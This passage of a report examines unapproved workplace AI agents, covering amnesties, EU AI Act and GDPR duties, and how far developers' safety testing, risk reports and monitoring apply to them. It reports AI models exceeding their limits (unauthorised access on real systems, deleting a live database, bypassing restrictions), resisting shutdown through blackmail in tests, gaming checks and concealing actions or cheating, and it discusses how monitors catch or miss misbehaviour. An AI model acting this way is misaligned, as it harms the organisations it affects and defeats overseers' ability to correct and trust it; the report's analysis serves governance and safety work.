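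An amnesty gives employees a limited period to declare existing agents without punishment. The Meta executive's approach discouraged disclosure, because anyone on his team who had already installed OpenClaw had good reason to remove it quietly or keep it secret. Either way, the company would not learn what the agent had accessed or changed. An amnesty should cover the failure to ask permission, but not data theft or running an agent after permission has been refused. It works best if employees also gain something by coming forward. The analyst is more likely to do so if IT offers to maintain the connection to the ledger than if it only promises not to discipline her.

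The case for registration rests on this kind of reasoning and on the history of spreadsheets. Showing that amnesties bring many agents to light, or that registered agents cause fewer losses, would require a count of agents before and after. An employer could collect that evidence with little effort by running an unannounced scan shortly before an amnesty and another after it, then checking how many agents from the first scan had since been registered.

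### Legal duties that require a list

The EU's AI Act gives employers another reason to know which agents they have. It puts duties on "deployers", defined as any person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity (SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes the definition). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment or to assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that a manager builds to rank job applicants is probably high-risk, though the invoice agent almost certainly isn't.

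Under European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor how it works, and suspend it and tell the authorities if it presents a serious enough risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work.

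An employer can't carry out these duties for an agent it doesn't know about. But the duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The same regulation keeps the rule that the Act covers most high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that wants to rely on this rule for the manager's ranking agent will have to show when the manager started using it and what has changed since. This makes records more important, because those facts are hard to establish for a script whose author edits it whenever it goes wrong.

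Two sets of duties under the EU AI Act already apply. Since February 2025, employers that deploy AI have had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use it sensibly. The July 2026 changes softened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level, as far as possible, to taking measures that support its development. These measures must still take account of the context in which staff use AI, which an employer can't do well if it thinks its staff only have chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the Act has also required some providers and deployers to tell people about their use of AI and to mark AI-generated content. These requirements could matter for an agent that writes to customers but would hardly affect one that fills in a ledger.

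It is uncertain whether an employer counts as the deployer of a shadow agent, and Canale and Soulis decline to claim that it does. An employer could argue that a tool it never allowed wasn't under its authority, while a regulator could answer that the employee was doing the company's work with the company's data. The employer's argument gets much weaker if the employer has found the agent and let it keep running.

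The GDPR leaves less room for that argument because its duties arise from the use of personal data. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller", and another company that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". The two need a contract that limits what the processor may do. When the analyst connects her mailbox to an outside agent service, she gives it access to invoices and emails that contain names, addresses and perhaps the bank details of self-employed suppliers. Her employer may then have a new processor with no contract and no entry in the records of data use that the law generally requires.

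Processors have their own duties. Suppose the analyst works for an accounting firm that handles other companies' invoices. The firm may use the data only on its clients' instructions, and it needs their authorisation before passing the data to another processor. Her agent could break both rules the first time it runs, even if it copies every figure correctly. If the agent service then suffers a breach, the firm must tell its clients without undue delay. The clients generally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. To meet that deadline, they need to know whose data the agent had read, but the analyst may be the only person who can tell them, and she has not told anyone about the agent.

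## What a model developer's safety assurance covers

The finance analyst's invoice agent calls a language model that a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trained and tested. That company's safety assurance, meaning its evidence and commitments that the model is acceptably safe to use, may be the only safety work done on any part of a shadow agent. The employer never reviewed the agent, and the analyst probably tried it on only a few invoices.

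Each part of a developer's safety assurance is evidence about something different. The tests in a system card show how the model behaved in situations the testers chose. A risk report estimates the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe. Safeguards and account monitoring act on requests that reach the developer's servers, and a usage policy records what customers agreed to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly distinguishes between a model's trained behaviour, measures that detect and stop harm, and limits on access.

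### System cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Training stores that behaviour in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output, so any agent that uses the same weights has it too. The test results on behaviour are therefore the most useful part of the assurance for a home-made agent.

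The developer's safety assurance is still evidence about the model, not the agent. The analyst wrote the instructions, connected the tools and gave the agent her own permissions, and no system card covers that combination. The behaviour seen in testing may not carry over to it.

Some of the testing also covers dangers that have little to do with office work. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment helps to judge whether the model could speed up AI development, but it helps very little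 in predicting whether an agent will make ordinary office errors, such as paying a supplier twice.

System cards do contain warnings that employers could use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. The second resembles what happened at PocketOS, where a coding agent ran into a credential problem and deleted the live database.

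One of these tests shows why trained behaviour and safeguards need separate assessment. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 real internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so AISI was relying largely on its training to keep it within bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The result doesn't show how many of the nine cases the safeguards would have prevented. A hacking exercise is also more likely to prompt such behaviour than routine office work such as processing invoices.

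### Risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that its models, as used at the time, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low".

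Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight ways in which misalignment could lead to a catastrophe. Six concern AI development, including a model sabotaging safety research, hiding a backdoor in code or copying itself to outside computers. The other two concern interference with other well-funded AI developers and with major governments. An unapproved agent in a government ministry could conceivably play a part in the last of these, but none of the eight covers one that processes invoices at an ordinary company.

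Much of Anthropic's argument depends on catching a misbehaving model. Anthropic reasons that a model doing serious harm inside the company would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, and that it would detect at least one and respond. Suppose a model makes *k* attempts, a share *m* of them fall on monitored systems, and the monitors spot each of those with probability *q*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

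1 − (1 − *m* · *q*)^*k*

If a model attempts misbehaviour 20 times, with 90% of attempts on monitored systems and a 30% chance of spotting each of those, the chance of catching at least one is 99.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show how mediocre monitoring can still protect well against repeated misbehaviour. The protection is weaker if the model can tell where the monitors are and avoids them, and it requires the monitors to be running. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* a disclosed case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

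Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from customers' use to be "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". For most threats from internal use, it omits the "somewhat". Part of its reasoning is that external use, presumably meaning the sort that could lead to a catastrophe, is probably lower in volume and more conservative. This doesn't mean that customers' agents seldom delete databases. The PocketOS deletion was a disaster for car-rental companies but far too small to count as catastrophic in the report.

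### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

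This matters for ordinary agents because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still be capable of emptying a mailbox. An assurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities also has to be renewed as models improve. The report covers models up to 15 July 2026, and by September METR was already evaluating a newer one, Mythos 5.1.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

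METR has since had much more access, but readers may not have. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low there too, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement for much of either conclusion.

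In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues that, besides the problem of access, AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. If she is right, an employer can't treat a good risk rating as certification that a model has been tested against a set safety standard.

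Google's models have had some outside scrutiny of this kind. METR assessed misalignment risks for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with the participation of Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The report covered the agents these companies use themselves, not those their customers build.

A developer can also change its commitments after an employer has relied on them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the third version of its safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

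### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI is trying to give its assurances a firmer structure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft will be hard.

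OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the wider system. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before its release to customers. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. The company relies on different protections at each stage, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

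| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff, in real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developer intends. Classifiers are programs that judge requests or actions and block dangerous ones. Isolation, which limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach, is a main protection only in research. The analyst uses the model at the external stage, where she or her employer decides what it can reach.

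OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on Auto-Review, a check that sends risky-looking actions back to the user. An employee's home-made script has a check like that only if its maker adds one. OpenAI also has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That control covers research jobs, so an employer has to stop a runaway script by revoking its key or ending the program.

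In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI notes that its research settings "differ from those in which customers use our released models". Models in research may not have finished their safety training, so strict isolation makes more sense there. Customers shouldn't treat the 35-second stop, or the isolation that OpenAI repeatedly attacks to find weaknesses, as protection for an agent in a finance department.

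### Safeguards, monitoring and usage policies

Safeguards on the developer's servers mostly target a few extreme dangers. OpenAI's classifiers, for example, are meant to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it required stronger safeguards for the model's release. These might stop someone from turning the invoice agent into a hacking tool. But nothing would trigger them if the agent entered euros as pounds, because a request to add a ledger line looks the same whether the amount is right or wrong.

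After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for accounts involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. An investigator can find patterns across many requests and connect several accounts, which a filter that sees one request at a time can't do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors models across "most internal and external uses" and all internal uses that involve tools. Agents always use tools, but OpenAI doesn't promise to monitor all of its customers' tool use, so some customers' agents may not be monitored.

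A usage policy is the set of rules a customer accepts to use a model. It gives the developer grounds to close an account and makes the customer responsible for using the model properly, but it isn't evidence that anyone follows the rules. With a shadow agent, the analyst accepted the policy, possibly through a personal account, and her employer may never have seen it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments, would divide these duties in law among developers, services that host and run models, organisations that offer AI applications to end users, and the users themselves. It says governments should require each group "to secure the systems they control". OpenAI would then be responsible for its servers, and the employer for the mailbox and the ledger.

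### Laws that bind developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

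New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The same article reports that the Act will require developers above the $500 million threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

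None of the three applies directly to an agent that an employee builds, because the employer hasn't trained a frontier model. They could affect it indirectly, by making the underlying model safer or by requiring its developer to report a serious incident. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models OpenAI has released to customers, so it may well cover the model behind the invoice agent. But the risks it addresses start at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

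### One agent, four routes

Suppose the analyst's agent is a short Python script. She can change where it gets its model by editing the address it calls, the key it uses and the model's name. She has four options:

- **The developer's own service.** Her requests go straight to the developer's servers.
- **A cloud reseller.** A cloud company hosts a copy of the model and answers her requests itself.
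- **An aggregator.** One account gives her access to many companies' models, and the aggregator forwards each request to a developer or another host.
- **An open-weight model.** She downloads weights that a developer has published and runs them on her laptop. Many developers keep the weights of their best models private, so this will often be a different model.

The table shows what each route leaves in place if no contract adds anything.

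| Part of the assurance | Developer's service | Cloud reseller | Aggregator | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, as tested in the system card | Yes | Yes, if it is the same version | Yes, if every host runs the same version | Only if a card exists and nobody has altered the weights |
| Risk report | Covers customers' use in general | The same | The same | Only if the developer's report includes this model |
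| Developer's server safeguards | Yes | Only if the reseller runs them too | Only if the request reaches the developer, or a host that runs them | No |
| Monitoring of her account | By the developer | By the reseller | By the aggregator | None |
| Usage policy | Agreed with the developer | Only through the reseller's terms | Only through the aggregator's terms | Only a licence, if it has conditions |
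| Who outside the company can cut off the model | The developer | The reseller | The aggregator | Nobody |

Contracts can greatly improve the middle two columns. A developer can require a reseller to run certain classifiers, pass on its usage policy or report abuse. An employer that buys through a reseller should therefore ask which safeguards run, who reviews the logs and who would tell it about a problem. Using a reseller can also help the employer, because IT can find the analyst's key on the bill and revoke it if the key belongs to the company's own cloud account.

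An aggregator makes the developer's monitoring harder. If the aggregator sends every customer's requests through its own account, the developer may be unable to tell the analyst's requests from thousands of others unless the aggregator attaches an identifier for her. Investigators who want to follow one person across several accounts then need the aggregator's help. The developer could block the aggregator, but that would cut off all its other customers. The aggregator might also switch hosts between two Mondays, so that a different version of the model handles the second batch of invoices even though the script hasn't changed.

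Running the model on a laptop removes the most protection, but it lets the model read the invoices without sending personal data to an outside model provider. The analyst also becomes responsible for choosing the model. If she picks a compressed copy, or one that a stranger has retrained to refuse fewer requests, the original developer's tests are weaker evidence about what she is running. If the developer later discovers a fault, it can't recall her copy. Her employer is also less likely to find the script, because it no longer connects to a model provider.

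## Whether shadow agents undermine those assurances

A developer tests a model, but the finance analyst runs that model with her own instructions, tools and access to company data. The case that the developer's assurance doesn't cover her agent has four premises:

1. A developer's safety assurance rests on tests of a model in particular set-ups. A set-up is the combination of instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards around the model.
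2. A shadow agent is a different set-up from the ones in the tests.
3. The risk from a model depends on its set-up.
4. Nobody else tests the shadow agent.

If all four are true, nobody has good evidence that the agent is safe. This doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, since a ladder without a safety certificate may be as strong as one with a certificate. The developer's claims also remain true. A model's test score is still correct after the analyst connects the model to her mailbox, but her employer can't conclude from the score that the agent is safe.

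### Where the argument comes from

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is an early statement of this view. One of its examples is a phishing email, which is meant to trick the reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model, and that defences against misuse mostly have to be outside the model.

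The analyst isn't misusing her model, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. But her model lacks context too, because an invoice doesn't show whether the company's payment system automatically pays whatever is in the ledger.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar distinction from safety engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, which McDermid and colleagues call "downstream" safety. Researchers working on the most advanced models typically study "upstream" safety, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. Model developers mainly publish upstream evidence, but an employer whose employee has built an invoice agent mainly needs evidence of downstream safety.

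Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, so blanket statements either way don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and don't think training models to behave well is useless. Cullen's version is more useful for shadow agents because it leads to the empirical question of which of the analyst's risks training can reduce.

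### What developers test

Developers acknowledge that their tests can miss things. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the limits of the company's three main methods: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a model trained to work on a task for a long time failed when some staff used it, in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

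However, developers also draw evidence from real conversations. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same opening. OpenAI reports that the method also works for agents that use tools. If many customers already run invoice agents, a simulation could include situations much like the analyst's. The first premise is therefore too strong if "tests" means only scenarios that a developer invented.

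### How different a shadow agent is

The second premise holds more for some agents than for others. An employee who installs Claude Code is using Anthropic's own product, in which Anthropic tests its models. The employee's files and permissions are new to Anthropic, but the instructions and tools are mostly familiar. In the analyst's home-made script, the instructions, the tools and the loop that runs the model are all new to Anthropic.

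If IT approved the script without changing it, the script would still differ just as much from anything the developer tested. The second premise is therefore about home-made agents, approved or not, and applies only weakly to a shadow agent that an employee downloaded from a model developer.

Even professional testers can be wrong about the set-up they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An analyst who assumes her agent can reach only one mailbox could make the same kind of mistake, and she has less experience of checking what an agent can reach.

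### How the set-up changes the risk

A set-up can change what an action does as well as how likely the model is to choose it. The expected harm from one run is:

*H*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *s*) · *D*(*a*, *s*)

- *s* is the set-up, and the sum covers every harmful action *a*.
- *P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model chooses action *a* in that set-up.
- *D*(*a*, *s*) is the damage that the action then does.

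Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance per run of trying to delete a whole folder of invoices. If the agent's tools can't delete anything, the attempt does no damage. If they can, and losing the folder costs £50,000, the expected harm is £5 a run, or £5,000 over 1,000 runs. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the third premise would be true even if the set-up never affected a model's choices, and good training can't replace narrow permissions.

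Experimental work also provides evidence that set-ups affect those choices. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic paper from November 2025, compared a model's behaviour in chat and as an agent. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks used to develop Claude, and that it began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools without being trained to do so. The cause was reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic ones.

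Testing that model only as a chatbot would have wrongly suggested that the safety training had worked. But the model was experimental, and the researchers found remedies, including more varied safety training. The result shows that good behaviour in chat can fail to carry over when the model works as an agent, but not how often this happens in models on sale today.

An agent's instructions also affect its behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. When no rule forbade cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%, for instance by searching for published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour in detail and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more when told not to. A sentence such as "follow company policy" would probably help the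 analyst's agent, but she can't be sure without testing it on her model.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents in its set-up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

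These agents worked on tasks with automated checks, which most office work doesn't have. Still, several employees' agents could read and write in the same shared folder without anyone planning it. Testing each agent alone would miss this kind of influence, and an approved agent could copy bad behaviour from a shadow agent's work.

The set-up can also make a model look worse in tests than it is in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

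This is good news for employers, and it suggests that real use is not always riskier than testing. But it also supports the third premise, because the models behaved differently when the context changed. Use of a home-made agent with unusual instructions may differ from typical customer use as much as the tests did.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers could largely answer the argument if they could train a model to behave well in every set-up. The analyst's script would then inherit that behaviour from the model's weights, and her employer would have less need to test it.

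*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how to achieve this. It followed earlier tests in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to a summary of the results, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut blackmail in one such test from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the responses also included ethical reasoning.

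The best evidence that training carries over to different situations comes from a set of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text) worked as well on the blackmail test as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Training the model to advise people therefore also affected its own behaviour as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a good score alone can be misleading.

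The researchers also found a smaller effect. When they added tool descriptions and varied instructions to ordinary chat training, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail-style tests, even though the training tasks never required it to use a tool. Developers may therefore be able to prepare a model for set-ups like the analyst's without anticipating each one.

Anthropic's announcement of the research, quoted in *Teaching Claude why*, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, compared with blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. But this progress did not rule out failures in new scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person to act for them.

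Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the effects of some training methods carry over much better than others. An employer can't tell from a model's name which of its good behaviours will carry over to a new set-up. The employer can reasonably expect a well-trained model to behave better there than a badly trained one, but not to match its test results exactly.

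### Claude on real websites

Supervised agents also exceed their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of cases from the company's own work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies.

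*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the cases described in detail arose during harmless tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. An invoice agent could do the same by opening a password-protected attachment with a password it found in another email.

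According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. It also notes that people give agents vague tasks every day. The analyst is unlikely to write a list of websites her agent must not use.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. The cases come from one company and don't give a rate, so they can't show that shadow agents overstep more often than supervised ones. Supervision let Anthropic find the actions in its records, tell the agencies involved and switch off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. If the analyst's agent submitted a form it shouldn't have, the recipient might be the first to notice.

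### When employees choose the model

An employee who builds her own agent also chooses its model, perhaps because it is cheap, fast or familiar. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that shows how much that choice could matter. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

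*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts as cheating a case in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Other forms of cheating included tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary.

The middle column of the table shows some of the published rates as cases per 1,000 runs like those in the tests. The last column assumes that the agent has a comparable opportunity to cheat in only one run in 20, an invented figure.

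| Model | Cases in 1,000 comparable runs | Cases in 1,000 runs if 1 in 20 is comparable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 41 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 80 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 141 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 509 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 628 | 31 |

One employee's careless choice of model can account for most of the cheating by a company's agents. Suppose ten employees each run an agent 1,000 times on comparable tasks. Nine use GPT-6.2 Astra and produce 72 cases of cheating between them. The tenth uses Gemini 3.8 Flash and produces 628, or 90% of the total. Rates can also differ between versions from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Opus 5. An employer that approves an agent should therefore also approve the specific model it uses.

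No single ranking identifies the safest model, though. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. For an agent that reads invoices from strangers, that resistance could matter more than a low cheating score. The four open-weight models in the cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, so an analyst who runs an open-weight model on her laptop for privacy may be accepting more cheating.

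Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its tracker is still a useful addition to system cards because one organisation tested all the models in the same way.

### Why test rates are not workplace rates

A company can't use Gray Swan's percentages to predict how often its own agents will cheat, because the tests deliberately give agents opportunities to cheat and copying a clearly printed total into a ledger offers few. The invented figure of one run in 20 changes the result by a factor of 20, and nobody has measured the true figure for office work.

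An average can also hide large differences between tasks. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but an employee whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating nearly every time. The averages are uncertain, too. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The reported rate of bad behaviour also depends on the unit counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of results from an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of some tests in Claude Code. In monitoring, the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two figures measure different behaviours, and the tests began with part of the model's response already written, which makes bad behaviour more likely. A completion is also a single response from the model, and one agent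 run may include dozens. At 50 completions a run, one case in 10,000 completions would be about one in 200 runs.

Finally, a cheating rate doesn't include ordinary mistakes. An agent that enters euros as pounds by mistake hasn't cheated, so a model that never cheated in testing could still make that error every week. To estimate how often an agent goes wrong at work, the employer would need to run the actual agent on a few hundred real tasks and check the results, a kind of test that a shadow agent hasn't had.

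### Who else tests the agent

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. An employer can't commission a formal test of an agent it doesn't know about, so the analyst is the only likely tester. If she used an online agent builder, the vendor has presumably tested it, but not with her instructions and ledger.

Approved agents probably often go untested as well. Nobody appears to have measured how many employers test an agent before approving it. Approval may mean only that someone filled in a form or that a registry copied the agent from another platform. If a company has 50 untested shadow agents and 1,000 approved agents, and it tested only half of the approved ones, 500 of its 550 untested agents have its approval.

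This is a serious objection to treating the argument as specific to shadow agents. The problem is a lack of testing, and secrecy is only one cause of it. But approval helps even without a test, because the employer knows whom to ask when the ledger looks wrong, can limit the agent's permissions, and can switch to another model if the developer reports a fault.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped and deceived. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". An employer can apply it only to agents it knows about, so monitoring a shadow agent is left to the employee who built it, who may not know how.

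### What the developer can still see

Developers have a better reply for agents that call a model on their servers. The analyst's employer may not know about her script, but the developer receives every request it sends. The safeguards on those servers work the same way whether or not her employer approved the script. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that safety is a property of models, but they consider this kind of monitoring a potential advantage of closed models.

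A developer can also find rare faults that a single employer would probably miss. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 runs. A company that runs its agents 1,000 times a year has about a 10% chance of seeing it that year. A developer whose customers run 10 million agent tasks would expect 1,000 cases, and could retrain the model for everyone who uses it, including employees running shadow agents.

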